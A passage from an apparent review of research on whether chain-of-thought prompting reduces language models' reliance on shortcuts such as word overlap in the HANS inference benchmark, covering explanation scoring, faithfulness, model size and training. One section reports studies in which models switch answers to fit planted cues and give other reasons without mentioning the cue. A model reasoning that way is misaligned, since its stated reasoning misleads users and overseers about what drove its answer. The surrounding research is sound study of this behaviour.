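In all three examples, as in the Gemini-Pro trace, the label agrees with the analysis before it. These examples are evidence that cues can enter through faulty reasoning, but Yuan and colleagues do not report how often each of the three types occurs, or how often the same faults occur in traces that end in the right answer.

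They give some figures for distraction and argue that models pay more attention to the beginning of a text than to its end, because accuracy is usually lowest when the repeated clauses come first. Seven of the eight models scored lowest with the clauses at the start of the premise or the hypothesis, while GPT-4 scored lowest with them at the end of the hypothesis. The average effect is small, however. Accuracy was about 4 points lower with the clauses at the start of the premise than at its end, and about 2 points lower for the hypothesis.

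### Scoring explanations automatically

Reading thousands of traces by hand is slow, so Yuan and colleagues also score them automatically. Their internal consistency score is the percentage of traces without a contradiction. An existing NLI classifier estimates the probability of a contradiction between every pair of steps, including the final answer. If the probability for any pair is above one third, the trace counts as contradictory.

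This rule penalises long traces. A trace with *N* steps has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. If the judge wrongly flags a pair with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, a trace with no contradictions passes with probability:

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1 - f)^{N(N-1)/2}$$

If each pair of steps has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a trace of 5 steps (10 pairs) passes 60% of the time, while a trace of 8 steps (28 pairs) passes 24% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, because one badly worded step can cause several false alarms. That would let more traces pass, but longer ones would still pass less often.

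The threshold is also low enough that a trace can fail even when the judge gives the highest probability to entailment. For example, a trace fails with probabilities of 0.36 for entailment, 0.30 for neutral and 0.34 for contradiction.

Most models scored below 50% on consistency, and Yuan and colleagues infer that more than half of the responses are contradictory. They see these contradictions as an important cause of the models' errors on shortcut items. If so, accuracy and consistency should fall together. The table gives averages calculated from the eight models' published zero-shot CoT scores.

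| HANS items | Accuracy | Internal consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, entailed | 75% | 38% |
| Lexical overlap, non-entailed | 74% | 13% |
| Subsequence, entailed | 72% | 33% |
| Subsequence, non-entailed | 51% | 27% |
| Constituent, entailed | 73% | 38% |
| Constituent, non-entailed | 47% | 28% |

The non-entailed lexical overlap items have by far the lowest consistency, although the models did much better on them than on the other non-entailed items. GPT-4 got all of them right, but only 11.3% of its traces passed.

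This is likely because a good analysis often begins by restating both sentences. For a lexical overlap item, these might be "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and "The actor encouraged the lawyer", which many people would call a contradiction. The judge then finds a contradiction between two steps, even though the model has only restated the sentences. If so, the score partly measures how strongly the premise and hypothesis conflict.

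The judge may also use the shortcuts under study. If it relies on word overlap, it would miss the conflict between the first two steps of Gemini-Pro's trace, because "the professor recommended the bankers" appears in both. It might flag a sound step such as "The premise does not state that the professor recommended anyone" if it reacts to negation.

Yuan and colleagues average the consistency score with a semantic fidelity score to get an explanation quality score. Semantic fidelity is the similarity between BERT's numerical representations of the prompt and the output. It is between 83% and 94% for every model and dataset, so it does little to separate good explanations from bad ones. A trace can also score well by repeating the input, even if it then draws the wrong conclusion.

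The combined score for explanation quality is a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-4's explanations scored highest, at 72.9%, on the negation set, where its accuracy was lowest. They scored lowest, at 51.3%, on the non-entailed lexical overlap items, where it made no mistakes. Mistral-7B's explanations scored higher than GPT-4's on nine of the ten sets, but its answers were less accurate on nine of the ten.

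Some of the published figures also seem to be wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro have identical consistency scores on all four groups of subsequence and constituent items, which suggests a copying error. One explanation quality score is 126.8%, because the sum of its two parts was not halved.

When Yuan and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the answer rarely fell below 60% and was often far above the models' accuracy. The gap was wider on the shortcut sets, and they take this as a sign of heightened confidence in the shortcuts. But the gap would also widen if confidence stayed the same while accuracy fell. For example, a model that always reports 90% confidence is overconfident by 10 points at 80% accuracy and by 40 points at 50% accuracy. Either way, stated confidence gives users little warning of these errors.

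### Whether the answer follows from the reasoning

Mueller and colleagues measured how often answers depart from the reasoning. They used the two tasks described earlier, forming questions and changing verbs to the present tense, because a program can check both the reasoning and the answer. For example, to turn "The salamanders near my yaks that haven't entertained your unicorn have amused the newt" into a question, the model should move "have" rather than "haven't" to the front.

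The exemplars present the reasoning as Python code, with a named variable for each part of the sentence. This allows two measurements:

- **Reasoning accuracy** is how often the variables have the correct values, such as "The salamanders" for the main subject.
- **Faithfulness** is how often the answer agrees with those values, whether or not they are correct. If the model gives "The salamanders" as the main subject but its question begins "Have the yaks", the answer is unfaithful.

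Mueller and colleagues found that the soundness of models' reasoning and how consistently models followed it rose and fell together. They had expected low accuracy to come either from sound reasoning that models ignored or from faulty reasoning that they followed. The Spearman correlation between the two measures was 0.87, where 1 means that two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Each measure also had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy on sentences where a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

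This correlation does not come from HANS, where the prompts described grammar in ordinary sentences and the models only had to answer "Yes" or "No". It also compares models' overall scores, so it does not show that a model is more likely to follow its reasoning on the items where that reasoning is correct. A model that often fails to produce usable code might score badly on both measures for that reason alone.

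When a trace refers to a "subject", the model may not be using the term as a linguist would. In another experiment, Mueller and colleagues replaced variable names such as "main_subject" with invented words, and the accuracy of code-davinci-002 fell from 97% to 76%. With misleading names, such as "main_object" for the verb phrase, it fell from 98% to 83%. GPT-4's accuracy stayed at 96% or 97% throughout, apparently because it used the variables as the exemplars did, whatever their names.

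The wrong answers also revealed a shortcut that the test was not designed to detect. In the question task, models typically moved whichever verb had no negation to the front. They turned "The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak" into a question beginning with "Has" instead of "Hasn't". Half of the verbs in the exemplars were negated, so the exemplars gave the models no reason to do this.

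### Whether the reasoning mentions the cue

A reasoning trace can be consistent and lead to the answer without mentioning what influenced the model. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding a cue to the prompt that favoured one answer and checking whether the reasoning mentioned it. Models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, changed their answers to fit the cue and gave other reasons for them.

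Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, applied the method to reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Their procedure has two steps:

1. They ask each question with and without a cue, such as the claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They keep the cases where the model changes its answer to the one that the cue favours.
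2. Another language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges that the cue changed the answer. Repeating the text of the cue is not enough.

The table gives the percentage of changed answers where the reasoning acknowledged the cue. The last column is for the best of the models without reasoning training, which also wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best other model |
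|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the favoured option, as in the solved examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. Acknowledgments of the professor's opinion appeared in 59% of cases for R1 and 7% for V3. But when the user asked "Are you sure?", almost no reasoning from any model included an acknowledgment that the question had changed the answer.

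Some of these rates may be slightly too low because a few of the changes attributed to a cue probably had another cause. Models changed their answers in 1% to 5% of cases without any cue, while a cue typically changed 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. The rates also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions, though Chua and Evans found that the wording affected all models similarly.

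A reasoning model might also mention more cues just because it writes more. Chua and Evans checked for this by including cases where the cue had not changed the answer. The reasoning models still did better than the other models, and better than random mentions would predict, except when the cue was the inserted answer or "Are you sure?".

One of their examples shows how a cue can affect the reasoning itself. When asked which culture was known as the temple-mound builders, the model correctly answers "Mississippian" if there is no cue. When the cue is a professor who favours "Hohokam", one response claims that the Hohokam culture is associated with the temple mounds and does not mention the professor. A reader who saw only that response would think it was a factual error. Gemini-Pro's "syntactically identical" could likewise be a misreading, or a justification for an answer that the matching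 words had already favoured.

A similar test for word overlap would need a second version of each HANS item, with the same label but different words in the hypothesis. For the item about the manager and the professor, the new hypothesis could be "The academic suggested the financiers". If a model accepted the original hypothesis but rejected the new one, researchers could check whether its reasoning had relied on the matching words. The rates for inserted cues may not carry over to word overlap, because an inserted cue such as a professor's opinion is an explicit statement that a model can easily cite, while word overlap is a property of the sentences themselves.

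### Reasoning about garden-path sentences

Garden-path sentences lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", many readers first take the deer as what the man hunted, then find that "ran" has no subject. As in the subsequence items of HANS, the words "the man hunted the deer" appear consecutively in the sentence but don't form a grammatical unit. The disputed "knew the lawyer" template is also of a type that *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) classes as garden-path, since readers may take "the lawyer" as the object of "knew".

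Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people and language models questions about sentences, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?". People saw each sentence one word at a time and answered only 37.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 95.4% of simple questions such as whether the deer ran into the woods. The models received the whole sentence at once. The best, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, averaged 78%. Chain-of-thought prompting did not significantly change the results.

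Amouyal and colleagues count "no" as correct, but the accurate answer is "not necessarily", because the sentence leaves open whether the man hunted the deer. Scoring yes-or-no questions on HANS has the same weakness.

Variations on the sentences suggest that word overlap is only part of the problem. Models did better when the clauses were swapped ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"), which breaks up the misleading string "the man hunted the deer". But they also did better when "the child" replaced "the deer", even though the string "the man hunted the child" was still intact. Models, like people, were more likely to accept the wrong reading when it described a plausible event.

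In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) examined the length and form of DeepSeek-R1's publicly available reasoning on these sentences. The model wrote slightly but significantly more about garden-path sentences than about the reordered versions, and its reasoning tended to be longer where people made more errors. The difference was much greater for comparative illusions, which are sentences that seem acceptable until the reader tries to work out what they compare. One example is "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", which would make sense if it ended in "than boys did". On average, R1 wrote over 1,000 tokens more about the illusions than about the matching ordinary comparisons.

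The content of R1's reasoning is less like human reading. Its analysis of one garden-path sentence was fairly plausible, but on the easier, reordered version it repeatedly returned to whether the verb had an object, often continuing after it had reached an answer. Even for ordinary comparisons, the reasoning was most often about 1,000 tokens long, with a second peak at about 3,000. A long trace is therefore not a reliable sign that the model has found a real difficulty in the sentence, such as a misleading string of words.

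Traces of this length would also make the internal consistency score useless. A trace of 40 steps has 780 pairs of steps, so even if the judge wrongly flagged only one pair in a thousand, more than half of the traces without contradictions would fail. Many long traces contain real contradictions, because a reasoning model may propose one reading, reject it and adopt another. If the model rejects "the man hunted the deer" after proposing it, the contradiction is a sign that it has corrected the error.

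## Separating the effects of model size, training and reasoning

To separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of reasoning, researchers need at least four scores from one family of models: a small and a large model, each with and without CoT. With balanced accuracy (*BA*), which covers both labels, the extra benefit that CoT brings to the larger model is:

$$I = (BA_{\text{large, CoT}} - BA_{\text{large, direct}}) - (BA_{\text{small, CoT}} - BA_{\text{small, direct}})$$

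If *I* is zero, CoT changes both models' scores by the same amount. If it is positive, CoT helps the larger model more or harms it less.

Yuan and colleagues tested all four combinations in two families, LLaMA2 and LLaMA3. Most other studies cover only part of the comparison. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned models of two sizes that gave labels without reasoning. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, prompted models of four sizes with exemplars that contained only answers.

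| Study | Sizes within one family | Written reasoning | HANS scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | LLaMA2: 7B, 13B, 70B; LLaMA3: 8B, 70B | Without and with | By label |
| Bandel and colleagues | BERT and RoBERTa: base, large | Without | By label, lexical overlap only |
| Weber and colleagues | LLaMA and Alpaca: 7B to 65B | Without | Overall |
| Madaan and colleagues | Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B, 405B; three Mistral models | Without | Overall |
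| Mueller and colleagues | One size per model | Without and with | By label |
| Honda and Oka | One size per model | Without and with | Overall |

### Larger models without written reasoning

Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, then tested them on the lexical overlap items of HANS after one pass through the training data and after six. Each score is the median of six runs, which helps because single runs of BERT vary widely on these items. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

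| Model | Passes | MNLI | Entailed | Non-entailed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50.5% |
| BERT large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59.4% |
| BERT base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| BERT large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 54.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 90.6% |
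| RoBERTa base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87.4% |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96.0% |

The large version did better in all four comparisons, by 9 to 36 points of balanced accuracy, although the two sizes were never much more than 2 points apart on MNLI. This is good evidence that increasing model size can weaken the overlap shortcut without any reasoning.

The evidence on longer training is more mixed. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by subtracting accuracy on the non-entailed items from accuracy on the entailed ones. In the notation used earlier, this difference depends only on the entailment rate *R*:

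$$A_E - A_N = 2R - 1$$

For BERT base, the difference fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points with longer training, mostly because the model learned to answer "entailment" less often. The drop overstates how far it gave up the shortcut, since its balanced accuracy rose by only 2 points. Longer training made the other three models better at telling the two labels apart.

Bandel and colleagues suggest that size helps a fine-tuned model because larger models learn more from rare examples, and fewer than one in a thousand MNLI pairs contradict the overlap rule. To check this explanation, they ranked 3,000 unseen sentences by the probability other language models assigned them, then measured the perplexity of the pretrained models, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The large versions' perplexity was only 4% to 8% lower than the base versions' on probable sentences, but on improbable ones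 it was 15% lower for BERT and 33% lower for RoBERTa. These results fit the explanation but don't test it directly, and a prompted model that never trained on MNLI has no such counterexamples to learn from.

Larger model size helped less on PAWS, the paraphrase test with scrambled words. The large versions of RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another relative of BERT, scored 3 to 8 points higher in balanced accuracy than the base versions, but the best model labelled only 56.6% of the pairs correctly.

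A much larger model doesn't necessarily score better. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Si and colleagues in which GPT-3 and RoBERTa performed similarly on HANS after learning from MNLI, although GPT-3 is hundreds of times larger. The two models also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Weber and colleagues asked a related question, which is whether prompted models pick up cues from their exemplars as fine-tuned models do from training data. They compared prompted LLaMA and Alpaca models with fine-tuned RoBERTa on several tasks, using HANS and Adversarial NLI as the challenge sets for inference. For each task and type of model, they plotted the challenge score *y* against the ordinary score *x*, with both rescaled so that guessing gives zero, and fitted a line through the origin:

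$$y = \beta x$$

A slope *β* of 1 means a model does equally well on both sets. The slopes were significantly closer to 1 for the prompted models than for the fine-tuned ones. Challenge items may be harder, so the researchers also compared ordinary exemplars with exemplars from the challenge sets, testing on challenge items both times. The prompted models did almost as well with ordinary exemplars, while the fine-tuned models did much worse when trained on ordinary data.

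This seems to conflict with the result for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which rejected far fewer false entailments after seeing three MNLI pairs. The results may differ because Weber and colleagues balanced the labels of their exemplars and drew new exemplars for every test item, which would average out the bias of any single draw. Their comparison also confounds method with size, because even the smallest prompted model, at 7 billion parameters, was far larger than RoBERTa.

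Madaan and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of size, because the three Llama 3.1 models they compared were all trained on the same number of tokens. Accuracy on HANS grew with model size. None of these models had instruction training, and all did rather poorly without exemplars. A single exemplar improved accuracy significantly, and most of the gain came from the first three or four. Even the 530-billion-parameter model in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* was still sensitive to the choice of exemplars.

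The result of comparing two model sizes can also depend on how long the models were pretrained. Madaan and colleagues trained an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. The smaller model never rose above chance on HANS, SNLI or MNLI during that run, while the larger one soon outperformed it. The fully pretrained 8B release does better, so they conclude that small models learn these tasks late in pretraining.

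### Whether larger models use shortcuts more

Yuan and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts under direct prompting and with plain exemplars. They base this mainly on LLaMA2-Chat. The next table gives balanced accuracy and entailment rate for its three sizes, both calculated from the published scores and averaged over the three HANS shortcuts.

| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
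|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 53.7 / 66% | 57.3 / 91% | 56.0 / 63% |
| Exemplars without reasoning | 57.3 / 51% | 58.4 / 84% | 51.3 / 99% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 53.3 / 63% | 56.5 / 49% | 59.3 / 63% |
| Exemplars with reasoning | 54.6 / 66% | 53.0 / 63% | 64.0 / 61% |

Under direct prompting, accuracy on the non-entailed constituent items shows no consistent trend with model size. It is 25.4% for the 7B model, 0.8% for the 13B model and 34.9% for the 70B model. The 13B model scored lowest because it answered "entailment" to nearly everything.

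With plain exemplars, the same scores fell as model size increased, from 33.1% to 12.1% to 1.6%, and accuracy on the other two types of non-entailed items also fell with each increase. Most of the change was in how often the models answered "entailment", since balanced accuracy was only 6 points lower for the 70B model than for the 7B model. This might be because the larger models followed the three exemplars in the prompt more closely. ChatGLM3-6B, the smallest model in the suite, answered "entailment" to every HANS item with this type of prompt, so such a strong bias doesn't require a large model.

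Measuring shortcut use by the drop from a model's accuracy on ordinary MNLI items can also make larger models look more dependent on shortcuts than they are. Yuan and colleagues highlight this drop. Under direct prompting, the three model sizes scored between 40.0% and 42.2% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items, but the drop grew from 2 to 12 to 17 points because the larger models did better on MNLI.

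In his review, Lituiev marks the claim about size as "Not uniformly supported". He accepts it for LLaMA2 with plain exemplars, and for LLaMA3 on the subsequence and constituent shortcuts. He asks why it might not hold for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and objects that the paper reports no correlation between accuracy and size. A correlation across three sizes would be weak evidence on its own, even if the ranking were perfect, because three scores in random order fall steadily one time in six.

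LLaMA3 has only two sizes, and the direction of the effect depends on the shortcut. Under direct prompting, accuracy on non-entailed constituent items falls from 40.1% for the 8B model to 11.1% for the 70B model. Balanced accuracy also falls, from 59.6% to 47.5%, so the larger model is worse on constituent items overall. On subsequence items, accuracy on non-entailed cases falls by 8 points, but balanced accuracy rises slightly, from 68.3% to 69.8%. On lexical overlap items, the larger model's balanced accuracy is 9 points higher. Averaged over the three shortcuts, balanced accuracy is 71.5% for the 8B model and 71.0% for the 70B model.

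### Whether reasoning helps larger models more

On the constituent items, the balanced accuracy of the 70B LLaMA3 model was 12 points lower than that of the 8B model under direct prompting and 7 points lower with CoT. A gap remained with CoT because the 70B model accepted only 48.5% of the true entailments, although the two models scored similarly on the non-entailed items (68.6% and 71.6%).

Averaged over the three shortcuts, though, the largest models benefited most from written reasoning. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy when the prompt adds written reasoning, and *I* compares the largest and smallest model in each row.

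| Family and prompt | 7B or 8B | 13B | 70B | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, no exemplars | −0.4 | −0.7 | +3.3 | 3.8 |
| LLaMA2, exemplars | −2.7 | −5.4 | +12.7 | 15.4 |
| LLaMA3, no exemplars | −2.2 | not tested | +4.1 | 6.3 |

Only the 70B models gained. If every model answered all 9,000 items under both prompts, the standard error of *I* is about 1 point, so sampling error in the items is unlikely to explain the pattern. But HANS has only 30 templates, and a set with other templates might give a different result.

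Yuan and colleagues suggest that larger models have better comprehension but need the right prompt to use it. The results for individual shortcuts support this less clearly. Without exemplars, LLaMA2-70B gained 18 points on lexical overlap and lost 8 on constituent items, while LLaMA3-70B lost 6 points on lexical overlap and gained 13 on constituent items. An explanation based on general ability would have to account for both patterns.

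LLaMA2-70B's 12.7-point gain from reasoning with exemplars comes partly from undoing the bias towards "entailment" that exemplars without reasoning had caused. But its 64.0% average with reasoning is the highest of any LLaMA2 model under any prompt, so reasoning did more than restore its earlier performance.

GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, shows no such benefit. It averages 90.5% with direct prompting, 90.6% with zero-shot CoT, 90.8% with plain exemplars and 89.9% with exemplars that include reasoning. The benefit of CoT therefore doesn't keep growing as models get better at the task.

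### Code, human feedback and instructions

Mueller and colleagues attribute the differences between their ten models more to training than to size. Their best evidence comes from the two grammar tasks, forming questions and changing verbs to the present tense. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama did much better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at forming questions when a shortcut would give the wrong answer. Code makes up an estimated 20% of CodeLlama's training text and 4% of Llama 2's. Among the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, code-davinci-002 did best, and it was also trained on a lot of code.

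Mueller and colleagues suggest that code teaches a model to keep track of things over long distances and to handle nested structures, which helps with grammar. They also report that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained using people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), generalised worse on these tasks than similar models trained on human demonstrations. They call this finding preliminary. Training on ratings may reward a sensible meaning more than attention to sentence structure.

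On HANS, they found no significant advantage from code. Three pairs of models in their data allow comparisons between types of training. Each cell gives the second model's score minus the first's, in percentage points, with plain exemplars and then with exemplars that include reasoning.

| Pair | Main addition in training | Non-entailed items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → CodeLlama | Code | +1 / +28 | −2.0 / −1.0 |
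| text-davinci-002 → text-davinci-003 | Human feedback | −21 / −9 | +2.0 / −3.0 |
| PaLM → Flan-PaLM | Instructions | −21 / −9 | −9.5 / −4.0 |

With reasoning, CodeLlama was far more accurate than Llama 2 on non-entailed items, but it also rejected many more true entailments, and its balanced accuracy was slightly lower. Mueller and colleagues conclude more generally that code training makes CoT more useful, but there is no sign of this on HANS, where reasoning lowered balanced accuracy by about the same amount in both models. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of code training, because CodeLlama is half the size of Llama 2 and had extra training on demonstrations, while Llama 2 ran in a compressed form to fit on one graphics processor.

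The other two pairs differ by the same amount on the non-entailed items but by different amounts in balanced accuracy. Text-davinci-003 answered "entailment" more often than text-davinci-002 and was about as good at telling the labels apart. The standard error of each difference in balanced accuracy is about 2 points, so the gain of 2 points and the loss of 3 could both be due to chance. The HANS results therefore give little support to the idea that human feedback harms generalisation.

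Flan-PaLM did clearly worse than PaLM with plain exemplars. This is the cleanest of the three comparisons, because both models have 540 billion parameters and nearly the same training text. One possible cause is that the added instruction data included crowd-written NLI pairs with the overlap cue, although Mueller and colleagues did not test this. Weber and colleagues, by contrast, found that their instruction-tuned Alpaca models were slightly more robust than the LLaMA models they were made from. Whether instruction training strengthens a shortcut probably depends on the instructions.

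Training can also change scores a lot while model size stays about the same. Mueller and colleagues estimate that text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are the same size. With plain exemplars, their balanced accuracies were 69.0%, 81.5% and 83.5%. OpenAI changed several things between the first model and the other two, including how much code they were trained on, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single change.

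### Contamination

A model may do well on HANS because the test was in its training data. This would be hard to distinguish from an effect of size, since larger models can memorise more text. It could also hide a benefit of reasoning, because a model that has memorised the answers can score well without reasoning.

Madaan and colleagues searched for eight-token matches and found almost none in HANS. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely in the two models they trained, but it is weaker evidence about other models. The search is also poorly suited to HANS, because a sentence such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" is shorter than eight tokens. A match would have to run from the premise into the hypothesis, which depends on how a web page lays out the pair.

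The templates are a greater concern than the individual items, because a search for copied items would have missed the new pairs generated from the templates that raised BERT's score to 100%. Anyone can generate more such pairs.

Before training, the Megatron-Turing team removed text that matched its evaluation tasks (*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*). For closed models, Mueller and colleagues tried prompting the models about whether their training data included the test data. The GPT models' responses did not indicate training on the data for the grammar tasks, while responses from Google's Bard, which was not part of the study, indicated training on datasets like HANS. Neither result is reliable, because models often generate false statements about their own training. Testing the models on new templates with a different vocabulary would be a better check.

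### Ceilings

When a model scores almost perfectly without reasoning, CoT can hardly raise its score but can easily lower it, as with GPT-4 on lexical overlap. Some HANS labels are disputable, so the highest meaningful score is probably a little below 100%.

A low ceiling also distorts comparisons between models. With zero-shot CoT, GPT-4 gained 6.7 points of balanced accuracy on constituent items, and LLaMA2-70B gained 18.3 points on lexical overlap. Measured as a share of the errors that each model had made before, GPT-4's improvement was the larger one:

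$$\frac{95.0 - 88.4}{100 - 88.4} \approx 57\% \qquad \frac{72.1 - 53.8}{100 - 53.8} \approx 40\%$$

The gain in accuracy points is useful for estimating how many more answers will be correct, but the share of errors removed is a fairer way to compare a strong model with a weak one.

Ordinary NLI datasets have a similar limit. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the 405B model's MNLI answers that were marked wrong and found all of them open to interpretation. In some cases, the model had given the same answer as most of 100 human annotators. A strong model's errors on MNLI are therefore poorly suited to measuring an effect of reasoning. On ANLI, by contrast, even their best model scored below 70%.

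### Newer models and reasoning models

The GPT-4o and Gemini models that Honda and Oka tested reached 85% to 89% on HANS with exemplars that argue for every label. These scores are no higher than GPT-4's average in Shortcut Suite, but the prompts and items differ too much for a direct comparison. These models also predate the leading models of 2026.

The most interesting model in that experiment is DeepSeek-R1-8B, the Llama model with reasoning training. With plain exemplars it did slightly better than Gemini 2.0 Flash on HANS but far worse on SNLI. Since HANS has two labels and SNLI has three, a fair comparison has to correct for guessing:

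$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

| Model | HANS, corrected | SNLI, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 49% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 86% |

Practice in step-by-step reasoning might help more with the sentence structures in HANS than with everyday judgments about photo captions. To test this, researchers would have to give the same prompts to the original Llama model, without the reasoning training. The label "plain exemplars" is also uncertain, because a reasoning-trained model may reason before answering even when the exemplars contain no reasoning.

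The same uncertainty affects newer tests of CoT prompts. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) compares a prompt that asks only for the label with one that asks for short reasoning first, using four sets of inference problems. Each problem has several premises and a conclusion to judge. Experts wrote the FOLIO problems, and the ProverQA problems need six to nine steps. The table gives accuracy with the label-only prompt, then with CoT.

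| Model | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6 → 82.4% | 89.8 → 87.1% | 71.0 → 71.4% | 100.0 → 99.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 79.1 → 76.4% | 96.4 → 96.0% | 59.0 → 59.0% | 100.0 → 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.0 → 76.9% | 53.3 → 72.9% | 49.0 → 59.0% | 76.0 → 98.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.1 → 85.2% | 83.6 → 85.3% | 71.9 → 63.8% | 100.0 → 100.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 85.2 → 83.5% | 92.9 → 93.8% | 76.2 → 71.9% | 100.0 → 100.0% |

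Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 10 to 22 points on each set. The other four models gained almost nothing, and on ProverQA they lost 3 points on average. Each set has only 182 to 225 problems, so most of these four models' individual changes could be due to chance.

Reasoning may still help those four models, because a model with built-in thinking can work through a problem before it replies, even if the reply contains only a label. For such a model, the comparison measures only what the extra instruction adds. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite may have gained so much because it did little built-in thinking with the label-only prompt, but the accuracy figures aren't enough to confirm this.

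Canoğlu and Qara also found that models often derive useful intermediate facts but then fail to combine them, and answer "uncertain" instead. They had each model write a structured proof and used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical deductions, to keep only the valid steps. When the model had answered "uncertain", the prover tried to settle the question from the premises and those steps. This raised average accuracy on ProverQA from 65.0% to 78.8%. If a model failed to use its own analysis on HANS, reasoning could likewise appear not to help. But the ProverQA problems test long deductions rather than resistance to word overlap, so they can't show whether newer models still use the overlap shortcuts.

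None of these studies tests the same reasoning model on HANS with thinking on and off. The closest substitute is the earlier test with nested clauses, in which thinking almost removed Claude's dependence on plausible meanings but did not do the same for Gemini or DeepSeek. A similar test on HANS would keep the weights and prompt fixed and report both labels for each template. It would also need new templates to limit contamination and to include sentences hard enough that the model makes errors with thinking off.
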